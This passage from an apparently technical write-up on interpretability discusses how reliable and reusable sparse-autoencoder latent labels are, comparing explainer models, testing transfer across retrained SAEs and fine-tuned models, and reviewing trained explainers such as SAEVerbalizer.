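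The records have some gaps. Neuronpedia lists a dated version for some explainers, such as the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For others it lists only a general name, such as "gpt-4o-mini", and the provider can update the model behind that name. The method page also shows only one short excerpt beside each label, but reproducing a label exactly would require every context in the prompt.

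Users can request new labels through the site's API. He, Zhao and colleagues obtained labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way and compared them with the default labels. They tested two layers from each of three subject models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over the six layers. The generative accuracy measure comes from SAGE, and the input and output tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

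| Labels | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (GPT-4o mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |

The newer explainers did clearly better on the first two measures, both of which depend on writing text that activates the latent. The gain was larger than the earlier comparisons found among 2024 explainers, perhaps because precision counted for little in most of those comparisons. The newer labels may also have come from a different prompt, so part of the gain might not be due to the explainer. The gain was also uneven, and on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, generative accuracy was slightly lower with GPT-5's labels than with the defaults.

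The default label for one Gemma latent was far too broad, a problem shared by many of the default labels. The label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence written to fit it didn't activate the latent at all. A sentence about the Dart programming language reached an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6, so the recording didn't include the latent's strongest activations.

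### What to redo after retraining

When a developer trains a new SAE on the same subject model, the old labels no longer apply, because latent 500 in the new SAE has no particular connection to latent 500 in the old one. The developer has to encode the corpus again, select new contexts, and write and test new labels. She can skip rerunning the subject model if she stored its raw activation vectors, as Goodfire did for Kimi K2 Thinking.

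He et al. found that latents with similar decoder directions often had related meanings, which makes it tempting to copy labels between SAEs by matching directions. They collected 35 neighbours of one latent for historical events that harmed people, drawing on three SAEs, and all had labels about wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The most distant pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, while the highest similarity among tens of thousands of random directions was about 0.1.

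But related latents can still need different labels. The wider SAE had a latent that fired only on Brexit, and its nearest match in the narrower ones was labelled "historical movements", which would have been much too broad for the Brexit latent. Labels from matches are more useful as candidates, which the researcher can test on the new latent's own contexts before generating a new label.

If the subject model changes but the SAE stays the same, the labels may still be accurate. He et al. trained SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and ran them on conversations in the instruction-tuned version. Except at the last layer, neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active latents rose significantly. For one SAE in the middle of the model, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the tuned one.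 They caution that the smaller increase may just mean that the chat task is less sensitive to errors.

These tests measured reconstruction, not whether each latent still fired on the same things. During fine-tuning, a latent could keep its direction but start firing in new contexts, such as on the tokens that open a chatbot's reply. Goodfire found that SAEs trained on web text or on a base model transferred less well to chat, and suspected that these SAEs had missed latents on the special tokens. Before reusing old labels, one should therefore record the new model's activations on text like its users' and rescore a random sample of the labels. If the new scores are close to the old ones, only the latents whose contexts have changed noticeably need new labels. A model trained from scratch needs a new SAE and new labels for all its latents.

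Labels can also go out of date when neither model has changed. Explainers improve, as the comparison with GPT-5 shows, and once a provider retires an old one, nobody can rerun the original prompt on it. Hosted services also close. Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo and API by February 2026, which is a good reason to export any labels a project depends on. Each exported label should come with the versions of the subject model and SAE, the corpus, the contexts shown, the prompt, the explainer, the date and the score.

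Explainers trained to read a latent's direction could avoid much of this repeated work, because they don't need activations recorded or contexts selected for each new SAE. Meng and colleagues trained the best version of SAEVerbalizer on 48,000 pairs of directions and labels from one Gemma Scope 2 SAE. For randomly drawn latents that it hadn't seen, its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 56% of the time, and on a different SAE at the same layer, agreement was 64% to 66%. The judge was lenient, accepting explanations broader or narrower than the reference. The training also depends heavily on example-based labels, since all 48,000 came from Neuronpedia, filtered by a language model that compared them with activating contexts and discarded the poor ones. Agreement was still 36% to 41% with only 1,500 pairs, so the method can work with far fewer labels, though it still needs some.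 The test latents passed the same filter, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on the many latents with no clear pattern in their contexts. SAEExplainer, a similar system by He, Zhao and colleagues, also learns from Neuronpedia labels at first, but then trains on its own explanations, preferring those that lead another model to write text that strongly activates the latent. Its average generative accuracy was 48.6%, higher than with GPT-5's or Claude's labels, although that measure is very close to what the training rewarded.
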